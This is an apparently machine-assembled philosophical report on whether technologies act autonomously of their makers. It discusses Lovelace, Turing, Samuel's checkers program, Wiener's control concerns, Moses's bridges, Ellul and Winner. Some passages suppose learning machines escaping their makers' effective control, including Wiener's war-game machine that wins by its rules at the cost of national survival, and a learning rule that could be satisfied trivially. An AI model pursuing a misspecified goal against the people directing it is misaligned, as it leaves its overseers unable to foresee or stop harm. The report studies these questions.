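# Can a technology be autonomous of the people who build and direct it?

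## What would it mean for a technology to be autonomous?

Philosophers of technology have long disagreed about how far technologies stay under the direction of the people who make and use them. On the instrumental view, technology is only a means, and its behaviour reflects the wishes of those who design and operate it. Critics answer that some technologies behave in ways that nobody chose or could foresee, which makes it hard to trace what they do to any person.

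According to Feenberg's *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (2003), the ancient Greeks distinguished nature, which brings itself into being, from artefacts, which need something else to bring them into being. They also thought that an artefact's purpose belonged to the craft that produced it and was not a matter of opinion. In the modern common-sense view, artefacts still depend on people, but people freely choose the purposes their tools serve. Doubts about this view grew with industrial machinery. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a country bans all machines because its people believe that steady technical improvement could lead to a race of machines that would replace humankind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* (Franssen, van de Poel et al., revised July 2026) treats the book as a turning point in how people judged technology. Computers raised the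 issue again in 1960, when Arthur Samuel and Norbert Wiener disagreed over whether a machine can do anything that people did not put into it.

### The lever

A lever is a rigid bar that turns on a pivot. The distance from the pivot to the point where a force acts is an arm, and the rule that connects the two ends is short:

output force = input force × (input arm ÷ output arm)

A person who applies 100 newtons to the 2-metre arm of a lever gets 100 × (2 ÷ 0.5) = 400 newtons on the half-metre arm, enough to lift about 40 kilograms. In exchange for the greater force, the hand has to travel 40 centimetres to raise the load by 10. An ideal lever, with no friction and no bend in the bar, does exactly as much work on the load as the hand does on the lever.

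A lever illustrates the instrumental view of technology well. The person using it decides which load to move, when, and why, while the lever only multiplies their force, by an amount anyone can calculate beforehand by measuring the bar. Martin Heidegger put the view into two statements in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954): technology is a means to an end, and technology is a human activity. He thought the statements belong together because setting ends and finding the means to them is a human activity, and he did not deny that the definition is correct. Feenberg gives what he calls a cruder example, the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people kill people. Here the gun corresponds to the lever, and the shooter supplies the purpose.

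The comparison with a lever depends on two features, and a technology could lack either. The relation between input and output is known, and a hand stays on the bar for as long as the bar moves anything. A mousetrap has no hand on it when it snaps, though its maker knows exactly what it will do. A lottery drum has an attendant beside it, but nobody can work out which ball will come up. Some recent computer systems seem to lack both features. Machine-learning systems derive their rules of behaviour from examples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as able to adapt beyond their original programming in ways that make them harder to predict and control. People now leave some of these systems to work unattended for hours.

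### Four claims in one

With a lever it is easy to miss that the instrumental view contains several claims, because all of them come out true together. Stating them takes two more terms. A designer is whoever specifies, builds or trains a system, and an operator is whoever deploys or directs it in use. Either may be a company or a crowd of contractors. The claims are these:

- The *origin claim*: everything a technology does has its causal source in human choices.
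- The *content claim*: what a technology does is what its designers or operators wanted.
- The *control claim*: designers or operators can foresee, change or stop what a technology does.
- The *answerability claim*: some person or organisation can justly bear responsibility for what a technology does.

An ordinary thermostat is enough to distinguish them. Suppose an electrician mounts one in a flat, on a wall that backs onto a bakery's oven. The occupants set it to 20 °C, but the oven keeps the wall at 22 °C, so the thermostat never turns the boiler on and the far bedroom drops to 12 °C.

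The origin claim holds here because the manufacturer chose the switching rule, the electrician chose the wall and the occupants chose the temperature. The content claim fails, since none of them wanted a cold bedroom. Control depends on who is at home. Occupants who notice the cold can turn the dial up or have the thermostat moved. If they are away for a fortnight in January and a pipe freezes and bursts, nobody is there to change or stop anything, although a careful electrician could have foreseen the trouble. The control claim therefore covers three powers, to foresee, to change and to stop, and a person can have one of them without the others. Someone may be answerable even when nobody is there to step in. If the instructions warned against warm walls, the electrician answers for the burst pipe, despite not having wanted it and not having been there to prevent it.

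Suppose instead that the bakery opens two years after the installation and nobody in the flat knows about the oven. Human choices, including the baker's, still explain everything that happened, but it is much less clear that anyone deserves blame. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which harm occurs but nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. The thermostat has no intelligence, so a failure of the content claim, or even of answerability, is not evidence that a machine has a will.

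The origin claim is the safest of the four and supports the least. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022) defends it soundly against the belief that a machine-learning system is autonomous because it writes its own rules. The paper argues that the rules come from an algorithm that people defined and training data that people determined, and that they serve a task people set. But it then concludes that people have complete supervision and far-reaching control, which follows only if those who choose the algorithm and the data can tell what rules will result. They can change the data and train again, which is control of a sort, but to correct a fault this way, someone must first discover it.

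### Wanted, stated and done

The content claim refers to what people "wanted", which is hard to specify. The engineering literature usually presents design as a series of translations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A client arrives with needs or wishes. Engineers turn these into functional requirements, a list, as precise as possible, of what the device must do. They turn the requirements into physical parameters for the crucial components, and the parameters into a blueprint. After testing, they go back and revise earlier steps. The client's wishes are the weak point, because customers tend to focus on one or two features and cannot specify everything those features depend on.

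A specification states explicitly what a system must do, and people judge the system correct or faulty against it. Intended behaviour is what the designers or operators want the system to do, whether or not they have stated it. Actual behaviour is what the system does in use. In the flat by the bakery, the specification was to switch the boiler on whenever the sensor reads below the set temperature, and the thermostat met it. The intended behaviour was to keep the rooms warm. Many philosophers hold that one can define a malfunction only as a mismatch between actual and intended behaviour. By that standard, something in the flat malfunctioned even though every component passed its test.

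### Four things that go by the name of autonomy

Much of the argument over whether machines are autonomous comes from people using the word for different properties. They use it for at least four, and evidence that a machine has one of them is often no evidence that it has the others.

Engineers mostly use "autonomy" to mean *operational autonomy*, which is acting without human input at each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the autonomy of an AI agent (a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running software or sending messages) as the extent to which its designers built it to operate without a user's involvement. Software that runs calculations unsupervised in the background all day is highly autonomous in this sense, and so is a modern lift. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, quoted in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, covers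 machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", wording that similarly treats autonomy as something designers build in by degrees.

Scales of AI autonomy describe how work is divided between a person and an AI. One in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) runs from AI as a tool, where a person fully controls the task and uses the AI to automate the dull parts, through consultant and collaborator to expert, where the AI drives the interaction and the person gives guidance or does subtasks. Another scale in the compendium defines full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control, and the compendium reports that no such agents are yet in operation. An agent can fall well short of that standard and still do a great deal without oversight. Neither scale measures whose goals the work serves.

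Some writers think operational autonomy is not enough to make a system autonomous. According to *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, acting without human intervention is mere automation, and an autonomous system must also be able to put together and choose among courses of action, using its understanding of the world, itself and the situation. The paper also notes that roboticists typically use "autonomy" to mean that a machine decides without a human in the loop, while ethicists use it to mean a meaningful ability to make choices about one's own life. A reader who assumes the ethicist's meaning in a robotics paper will badly misjudge what the robot can do.

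*Unpredictability to the makers* is a separate matter, though people tend to call a machine autonomous when it surprises those who built it. Surprise counts against the control claim, or at least the part about foresight, but it doesn't affect the power to stop the machine. Unpredictability also has no fixed connection with operational autonomy. A lift runs all day without an attendant, yet its engineers can predict every stop, while a lottery drum is unpredictable by design but can do nothing until somebody starts it. The drum's unpredictability also doesn't imply that it has preferences about the numbers.

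A system has *autonomy of ends* if it pursues goals that are its own and not merely assigned to it. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, the ability to choose actions under goals that come from outside, from strong autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals and values. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* summarises a similar argument from *Fully Autonomous AI*, the paper it replies to. On that argument, a system built to maximise a fixed value may find ingenious means but cannot choose its ends, and full autonomy would require that it could change its goals. A route planner, for example, can find a road that none of its designers had heard of, but it is still looking for the quickest way to an address that somebody typed in. The present dispute over whether AI is a tool or an agent depends largely on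 whether any system yet has goals of its own.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) judges autonomy by whether anyone retains authority over the pursuit of an agent's goals, rather than by where those goals come from. An agent is a delegate if its owner gives it goals and keeps the power to revoke them. If the owner gives up all authority, the agent is autonomous, even though all its goals came from the owner. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) combine the two ideas by varying "self-directedness", which includes both freedom from outside control and generating one's own goals.

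It seems better to keep the control claim and the content claim apart. An observation satellite might go on photographing the coastline it was programmed to photograph after its owner has gone bankrupt and switched off the ground station. An agent in that position would count as autonomous on the authority test, which makes some sense because nobody can now call it back. But the satellite's goals still come from the company, so only the control claim has failed. The opposite case is at least conceivable. A system could form its own goals while its owner kept a working off switch, and then the control claim would hold but the content claim would be in doubt.

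The last sense is that *technology as a whole*, meaning all the devices and methods in a society, follows its own course whatever people want. Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology* mainly cites the French social theorist Jacques Ellul for this idea, who wrote that technique "has become autonomous". Feenberg explains that people still do the inventing, and the question is whether they are free to decide the next step or only follow laws internal to technical development. He gives the example of Japan in the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The state imported Western technology, firmly believing it would serve traditional values, but the technology soon appeared to be undermining them. Feenberg leaves open how far it really did, since Japan remains somewhat distinctive.

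Langdon Winner, a political theorist, shares Ellul's doubt that anyone firmly controls the process. But according to the encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology*, he blames people for losing control by ignoring the political side of technology, and he calls technology only semiautonomous. Ethicists of technology have since moved further from Ellul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shift towards seeing technical development as the result of human choices, "although not necessarily the intended result". At the scale of a whole society, this view keeps the origin claim set out above and drops the content claim. It tells us little about any single machine, since a country could lose control of industrialisation even if every loom did exactly what its weaver wanted.

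### Who holds the instrumental view

Crul (2023) observes in *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse* that firms, governments and consultants still largely talk about AI as a tool. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the related thesis that technology is neutral, because he thinks artefacts are dead matter and contain nothing that could bear value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of technology reject neutrality because design aims at goals and an artefact's functions make some uses easy and others hard.

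That majority rejects neutrality, though, and neutrality is not one of the four claims. A park bench with armrests that stop people lying down is not neutral between users, but it does exactly what the council that ordered it intended, so it is not a counterexample to the content claim.

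## Do machines only carry out what people put into them?

The best-known argument for the instrumental view dates from 1843, when Lovelace added her own commentary, *Notes by the Translator*, to an article by L. F. Menabrea on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In Note G, which the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

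Her remark is narrower than the claims people have since used it to support. She was describing one unbuilt machine and trying to keep expectations of it sensible. She also thought the engine would influence science indirectly. In the longer passage quoted in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she reasoned that putting mathematical truths into a form a machine could combine would show their relations in a new light. People might therefore learn something new by working with a machine that originated nothing.

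Alan Turing discussed the remark in 1950 while considering whether machines can think. He addressed one version of it, that a machine can never surprise us, and replied that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had worked out too hastily what to expect. He would assume that two voltages in a circuit were equal, forget that he had only assumed it, and be astonished by the result. This answer is weak on its own, because a critic can attribute the surprise to Turing's carelessness rather than to the machine.

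Turing's other answer is better. He thought people believe machines can't surprise us because they assume that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once, a fallacy he considered common among philosophers and mathematicians. Suppose a rule says to halve a number if it is even, and to triple it and add one if it is odd. Anyone who starts at 27 and keeps applying the rule will climb as high as 9,232 and take 111 steps to reach 1. The rule and the starting number determine all of this, but hardly anyone could predict it without doing the sums. A machine that did the sums would originate nothing in Lovelace's sense, so Turing's answer doesn't affect the origin claim, but it does refute the part of the control claim about foresight.

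Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he considered it cheating to arrange a machine's experiences so that it grew into "a previously intended form", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. By that standard, a machine has really learned only if its teacher did not fix the result beforehand.

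### A program that outplayed its programmer

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had such a program working by 1955 and showed it on television the following year. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he explained how it learned checkers (draughts in Britain). He preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on the learning. Checkers was still far too big to solve by exhaustive search, and nobody knew a procedure that guaranteed even a draw.

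To pick a move, the program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. It normally looks at least three moves ahead, and as many as 20 when captures are in prospect. It gives a score to the position at the end of each line, then works backwards on the assumption that it will always choose the line with the highest score and its opponent the line with the lowest. The score is a weighted sum:

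score = piece term + (w₁ × t₁) + (w₂ × t₂) + … + (w₁₆ × t₁₆)

The piece term measures who is ahead in pieces. Each *t* measures another feature of the position, such as how freely the two sides can move or who holds the centre, and each *w* is that feature's weight. Suppose the pieces are level and only mobility and the centre count. One move leads to a position worth +3 for mobility and −1 for the centre, and another to a position worth 0 and +2. With weights of 2 and 1, the first move scores 5 and the second scores 2, so the program plays the first. If the weights change to 1 and 4, the scores become −1 and 8, and the program plays the second.

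Samuel supplied a list of 38 features that he thought might matter to good play, and left the program to work out which 16 to use, how much weight to give each, and whether each should count for or against a position. After each of its moves, the program compares the score it gave an earlier position with the score it gets by looking ahead from the present one. If the later score is higher, the earlier one was probably too low, and the features that counted in the position's favour should get more weight; if it is lower, they should get less. The program keeps a running record of how well each feature has agreed with these corrections and sets the weights from that record. It reverses the sign of a feature that keeps pointing the wrong way, and moves one that predicts very little to the bottom of a reserve list, putting another in its place.

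The program practised by playing against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta was given Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from weights that were not working. Over one series of 42 games, the program made 1,039 sets of adjustments. By the end, the largest weight, which was negative, belonged to a yes-or-no term that combined mobility with control of the centre. Samuel had put that term on the list, but he had not decided that it should matter most.

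Samuel reported in the abstract of his paper that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. Wiener, writing a year later, gave 10 to 20 hours. Samuel's figure is the better one to use, though the difference matters little. Moves took up to about 30 seconds and games in the first test series averaged 68 moves, so ten hours would be roughly 18 games and twenty hours roughly 35. Over 28 games in that series, the program went from playing extremely poorly to approaching what Samuel called "a better-than-average player".

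Samuel was not an expert player. Wiener reports in *God and Golem, Inc* that after "a day or so" of practice the machine beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period, and that Samuel beat it again once he had taken some instruction. The program had outplayed only a casual player, but that is enough for the argument because this player had devised the program's way of learning and done most of the detailed programming himself.

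### Wiener on understanding that comes too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His main evidence was the checkers program. He noticed that people often take this belief to mean that a machine made by humans must always stay subject to them, and that they can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like. In this report's terms, they assume that the control claim follows from the origin claim.

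Much of his case concerns time. He accepted that people may be able to understand, sooner or later, the behaviour of any machine they can build. But a machine can act much faster than a person can think, so people may not understand what it did until long after it has finished. In his example, a driver whose senses and reactions are too slow may hit a wall before he can stop the car.

Wiener also compared the people in charge of such a machine to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot tell where his limbs are. Wiener's operators are standing next to a working off switch but don't have the information to know when to use it. The thermostat's owners in the previous section, by contrast, lost the power to stop it because they were away from home.

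His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This is a good example of a badly chosen goal, but a weaker one of a machine acting too fast for its owner to stop it. Six months is a long time, and anyone who walked through the warehouse would have seen the problem. The factory also doesn't need to learn anything, because a fixed program and an inattentive owner would produce the same pile of bottles.

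The military example fits his argument better. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably leave no one alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival, and people would not have six months to notice the problem.

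The checkers program lies between the two. Wiener claimed that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them. The word "completely" matters, because Samuel did have some control. He could stop his program, change its settings by hand or restore an earlier set of weights. When the first series of tests was erratic, he tracked down several causes and changed the program, and over 28 games Alpha's losses fell from twelve to four, though he warned that the two series were not strictly comparable. All of this came after the bad play it was meant to correct, which is what worried Wiener. But a lost game of checkers does no harm, so a late correction is good enough. The same programming methods would give much less control over something that could do its damage all at once.

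In his later book, Wiener put the point more carefully. He granted that "in one sense" the designer has built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer must have foreseen all its new habits. Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no difficulty beating his own program. This doesn't quite follow, because in noughts and crosses a player can know exactly how a perfect opponent will reply and still never win. Still, Samuel didn't claim to know his program's moves in advance, and months of steady defeats would be odd if he had known them.

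 How long the defeats went on is uncertain, though. Wiener gives only "a considerable period", which may have been shorter than months.

### Samuel on subsidiary intentions

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts printed in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. He says its apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". He adds that believing otherwise means believing in magic or holding that the human will is an illusion.

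Samuel's claim is that the program's moves express only his intentions. He can hardly have meant that programmers foresee every move, because he had lost to his own program. He intended the program to win at checkers and wrote rules for finding good moves. Those rules produced a weight for control of the centre, which produced a preference for one move over another, and nobody else's purpose entered at any step.

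Samuel's 1959 paper contains good evidence for part of this. The program could alter every weight except that of the piece term, which Samuel fixed by hand because it defined the task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and practice could only have made it better at losing them. Nothing in the learning procedure could have led it back to the ordinary game, because the program could work out how to pursue its goal but could not change the goal.

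Wiener mostly agreed that machines only carry out what people put into them. He warned people to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, which assumes that the purpose comes from them. In the early 1950s he had written that the machine's dangers were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not of an independent will. Samuel (1981) quotes the line with approval in a review that accuses Wiener's later followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Yet in an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener himself attributed the danger to people's "intellectual laziness".

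He was not entirely consistent, because in the 1960 article he also revived Samuel Butler's fear that machines will come to dominate, and argued that nobody can have a slave who is both completely intelligent and completely subservient. A checkers program is too limited to settle either point. But both men traced the failings of the machines of their own day to people, though they disagreed about whether this means that people were in charge when the failings occurred.

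### Intending a rule and intending its results

Samuel's argument depends on the word "derived". Someone who intends to be in Leeds by noon, and sees that only the 9.15 will get there in time, derives for themselves the intention to catch it. In Samuel's case, the machine does the deriving, and the programmer may never learn the result.

Suppose that in its twentieth game the program gives up a piece because a line several moves deep ends in a position with a better score. Samuel intended the program to play whatever move scored best, but he did not intend this sacrifice, since he had never seen the position and the weights that favoured it did not exist when he wrote the rules. His general intention does not become an intention to make this move just because a machine has worked out that the move satisfies it.

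Samuel's inference works only if whoever intends a rule also intends everything that follows from it. This is very close to the fallacy Turing criticized, that whoever knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. People adopt rules without knowing all their consequences, and they sometimes change a rule when they find out what it leads to.

A footnote in Samuel's own paper shows how easily a rule can have consequences its designer did not want. His learning rule tries to make the score of a position agree with the scores of later positions. A score that never changes would agree perfectly, so the program could have satisfied the rule by relying on features that have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel happened to think of this problem and prevented it by forcing the piece term into the score.

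Samuel did not think of everything. Bad play by an opponent often fooled the first version of his program. After 28 games, the program still had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner, which Samuel certainly had not wanted. His exception for malfunctions does not obviously cover this failure, since the program could follow its learning rules correctly and still not learn the ending. If he stretched "malfunction" to include anything the programmer did not want, his claim that a machine does what its programmer intends would be true by definition.

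The best answer on Samuel's behalf is that delegating a choice is itself a choice. A diner who asks for the cheapest dish on the menu, whatever it is, has ordered tripe if tripe is the cheapest. Samuel deliberately handed over the choice of moves, hoping for better ones than he could find himself. It seems perverse to call a brilliant sacrifice unintended because he hadn't pictured it. By that standard, a general who tells a captain to take a hill by any route he likes hasn't intended the attack that follows.

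This answer is partly right. The diner did order the tripe, and he should pay for it, but that doesn't mean he wanted it. How far the order reflects his wishes depends on how much he knew about what might arrive. Samuel knew that his program could make only legal moves and that the worst outcome was a lost game, so he could reasonably accept whatever it chose. The owner of the bottle factory also delegated, but he had not agreed to accept a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles. We can infer less about what someone wanted from their decision to delegate as the range of possible results gets wider and harder to survey. This is one reason modern trained systems, which have vastly more weights than Samuel's sixteen, are a harder case.

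We can also ask whether the person would recognise the result as what he was after. Samuel would surely have welcomed a winning sacrifice, but not a failure to finish off a lone king. Both follow from the same rules in the same way, so following from the programmer's rules cannot be what makes a result intended.

The argument from Lovelace to Samuel does support the origin claim. Samuel's choices and the moves of the people who played against his program explain how it came to play as it did. The content claim holds only for the general aim of winning at checkers, and it fails for some of the play that this aim produced.

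The argument gives no support to the control claim, because knowing where behaviour came from doesn't enable anyone to predict it or give them time to stop it. Samuel did keep a good deal of control, but that was because the stakes were low and he could halt the program and try again. The point about delegation gives some support to the claim about answerability. A person who hands over a decision without asking what might come of it can fairly be blamed for not asking. It is much less clear what to say about someone who asked every sensible question and still could not have known.

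## Can technology without intelligence escape its makers' intentions?

Wiener's bottle factory could have ruined its owner while running a fixed program, so a technology can produce results that nobody wanted without learning anything. Philosophers and historians have mostly argued this point with examples that don't involve computers, such as guns, road bridges, bicycles and power grids. Some ask whether a single artefact can carry a purpose other than its user's, and others ask whether a whole society's technology can follow a course that nobody chose.

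### Values in guns and speed bumps

Joseph Pitt's chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014) starts from the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. He begins his case that technology is value-neutral by defining a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Guns cannot endorse anything, so the definition alone would settle the matter, but Pitt admits that winning by definition would be cheating.

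He therefore adds two arguments. The first is that if a road bridge contains its designer's prejudice, someone should be able to point to it. The drawings give one number for the height of the bridge and another for the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled way to call one of them a value and not the other. The second is that so many designers, managers and marketers shape a product, each deciding by their own values, that nobody could tell whose values had ended up in it. One of his examples is the F-16 fighter, which can delight a crowd at his university's football games or kill people, depending on how someone decides to use it.

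The argument about pointing proves too much. Nobody can point to where a knife's function is or find a road sign's meaning in the paint, yet people can be wrong about both. The argument about numbers is better. It works well for a product that a committee designed, but less well where one powerful person set a dimension for a reason.

Pitt suspects that people deny neutrality to escape responsibility. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, he says, either the driver neglected the maintenance, or whoever installed or inspected the brakes did the job badly. But brakes can fail even when everyone has done their job properly, because of a flaw that no inspection would have found. Pitt infers that because people made the brakes, one of those people or the driver is at fault, so he supports the answerability claim with only the origin claim.

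Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes disagree with Pitt in another chapter of Kroes and Verbeek. They distinguish three things people might mean by an artefact's value. The intended value is what the designers hope to achieve. The embodied value is what the artefact has the potential to achieve because someone designed it for that. The realised value is what comes about in use.

One of their examples is a speed bump. Suppose a council intends to make a residential street safer, and its engineers lay a hump that jolts a car at 50 km/h but hardly disturbs one at 20. The hump embodies safety even before the first car drives over it. If the contractor had used too little asphalt and left a ripple that no driver noticed, the ripple would not embody safety, despite the council's intention. Whether the street actually becomes safer depends on the drivers. Some slow down, some enjoy the bump, and some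 switch to the next street, where there is a school. A racing circuit could install an identical hump to test drivers' skill, without expecting them to slow down.

This account is fairly strict, because a technology embodies a value only if people designed it for that value. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers design dikes to meet safety standards. A bread knife doesn't embody health, even though it helps people to eat, because nobody designs bread knives for health. A car's design causes pollution, but the pollution isn't an embodied disvalue because nobody designed the car to pollute.

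Embodied values, like those in the park bench's armrests, are consistent with the content claim, because a designer has to put them there on purpose. Only realised values are a problem for the claim, as when the traffic moves to the street with the school.

### Robert Moses's bridges

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) gives the most famous example of a purpose built into a structure. Robert Moses was in charge of many of New York's roads, parks and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s. About two hundred low overpasses cross his parkways on Long Island, some with nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, argued that Moses specified low bridges to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. This would limit access to the public park at Jones Beach for the poor and black New Yorkers who depended on public transport. Moses also vetoed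 a plan to extend the railway there.

The sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged this account in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He pointed out that parkway rules already excluded buses and lorries, and that low bridges were common on American parkways of the period. People without cars could also reach the coast by other roads. In a paper from the same year, which Pitt cites, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper class the story among the urban legends of their field.

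Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, later measured the bridges and reported in *Robert Moses and His Racist Parkway, Explained* (2017) that clearances on Moses's Southern State Parkway averaged about nine feet, against a little over ten on comparable parkways north of the city. The difference is decent evidence about Moses's motive, and it fits what one of his aides had told Caro. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the lower clearances, because a ten-foot bridge would also have stopped a twelve-foot bus, at least near the kerb.

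Joerges is right that the ban made the bridges redundant at the time, but they could still affect people's power later. A later government could repeal a ban quickly, while raising two hundred bridges would take years and a great deal of money. If Moses did intend to exclude people, the bridges allowed his wishes to outlast his time in office. The content claim would then be true of him, and the bridges would frustrate his successors' wishes rather than his own.

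Winner gives a clearer example of a hidden purpose. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago, where he was fighting the moulders' union. Unskilled workers could run the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time he had destroyed the union. Anyone who judged the machines only by their castings would have thought them a failure, though they did what McCormick wanted.

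The mechanical tomato harvester is harder to reconcile with the content claim. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s, and it cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even as tomato production rose, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner blamed a long-standing pattern in which agricultural research favoured big farming companies, and he knew of nobody who thought this was a plot.

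Whether the harvester counts against the content claim depends on which effects we include in "what a technology does". It picked tomatoes, as its designers wanted. If we also include the closure of thousands of farms, it did something they had not aimed at. The more effects we count, the less plausible it is that anybody wanted them all, and critics of technology as a whole count nearly all of them.

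### Ellul's argument

Jacques Ellul wrote about technique, by which he meant efficient methods of every kind, including management and propaganda as well as machines. *Ellul and Technique* describes technique as a system whose elements are so closely connected that a change to one affects the rest. The paper lists self-augmentation, or growth that feeds on itself, among the characteristics of technical progress.

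*Autonomous Technology*, Winner's 1977 book, examines Ellul's reasoning. People begin with ends such as happiness or justice, but over time they take these ends for granted and put their effort into finding better means. They judge the means by efficiency, and once they have measured it, they have nothing left to decide. Ellul says that a person in this position can only pick the most efficient method, which a machine could also do. People still seem to be choosing at every step, but the result would have been the same whoever they were.

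Winner stresses that, in Ellul's account, technique advances only by satisfying social needs and still rests on old middle-class ideals such as comfort and profit. Ellul's complaint was that nobody examines those ideals any more, not that machines have wills.

Even so, McCormick's moulding machines are a good counterexample. He paid half a million dollars for a worse way of making castings because he wanted to break a union. Ellul could reply that the machines were an efficient way of doing that, but then efficiency can't settle the choice by itself, because somebody has to decide what the method should be efficient at. Ellul's argument works best where everybody already agrees on that goal or no longer questions it.

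### How people can lose the steering without letting go

Winner thinks people are in charge of technology, but in *Autonomous Technology* he describes several ways they can still fail to control it.

He calls one of them *drift*, change that builds up from the side effects of decisions people made for other reasons. His best example is Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps (now usually called the Skolt Sámi), who herd reindeer in northern Finland. In the 1960s they replaced their skis and dog sleds with snowmobiles, which let them round up the whole herd in a single operation. They no longer spent the winter close to the animals, so tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because stampedes strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run a snowmobile, so they sold their animals and gave up herding. A highly egalitarian society quickly became unequal.

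The herders knew why they were buying snowmobiles, and no one forced them to. But they did not choose the inequality that followed, and by the time they could see it happening they had much less room to choose. Winner notices the same problem in democratic politics. People usually organise to protect an interest once they know it is under threat, but with a new technology they may not know until the damage has happened.

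Winner is less forgiving about side effects, which he says people who introduce a new technology rarely try to prevent. They even hope for some, in his view, because an invention that did only what its inventor intended would be a disappointment. He thinks city governments could have foreseen and limited the rise in urban noise, for example. In cases like that, the control claim is true and people failed to use the control they had. The Skolts' case is harder, since a herder could hardly have predicted that snowmobiles would lead to a class system.

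The *technological imperative* concerns what a technology needs to work. A car is of little use without fuel, repair shops and roads, each of which has its own requirements. When surgeons learned to transplant hearts, they created a shortage of donor hearts. The people who make the original choice often can't see how long the list of requirements will become, a situation Winner compares to having a child.

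The necessity here is conditional. People must build power stations if they want electricity, but the laws of physics don't require them to want it. Such wants become harder to reconsider, however, as people build their lives around a technology. Once a town has built its hospital, shops and housing miles apart on the assumption that everyone drives, a resident who says she could do without a car is probably wrong. Her grandparents had a choice about cars that she doesn't have, and may not have realised they were making it for her.

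Winner's most original idea is *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means available. He gives the example of mass testing in American schools. Computers could mark multiple-choice tests cheaply, but the tests did not measure how well students could write. According to an official of the testing organisation, teachers were warning that if the tests did not require writing, schools would stop valuing it. Schools had used tests to find out whether their students were educated, but were beginning to treat good test results as the goal.

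Winner argues that large organisations also do this deliberately. A company that has spent years and a lot of money on a complex system stands to lose heavily if customers change their minds, so it tries to control the demand the system was supposed to serve.

Reverse adaptation is a more serious difficulty for the instrumental view than drift. If a technology has changed what its designers or operators want, the fact that it does what they want no longer shows that they are in charge. But it is also much harder to prove, because people change their minds for good reasons too. A man who buys a car to get to work and discovers that he loves driving in the mountains hasn't obviously lost control of anything. To tell the cases apart, we need evidence that people would reject the new end if they thought about it. The teachers' complaint about writing is such evidence, but Winner often doesn't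 supply any.

### Bicycles, power grids and boilers

Other scholars replied that technology has no single logic for people to follow. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), studied the bicycle. People at the time disagreed about what would count as progress, although in hindsight the bicycle's history looks like steady progress from the penny-farthing, with its enormous front wheel, to the modern "safety" bicycle, with two wheels of similar size. Athletic young men liked the high wheel because it was fast and took some nerve to ride, while many women and older men thought it was dangerous and wanted something else.

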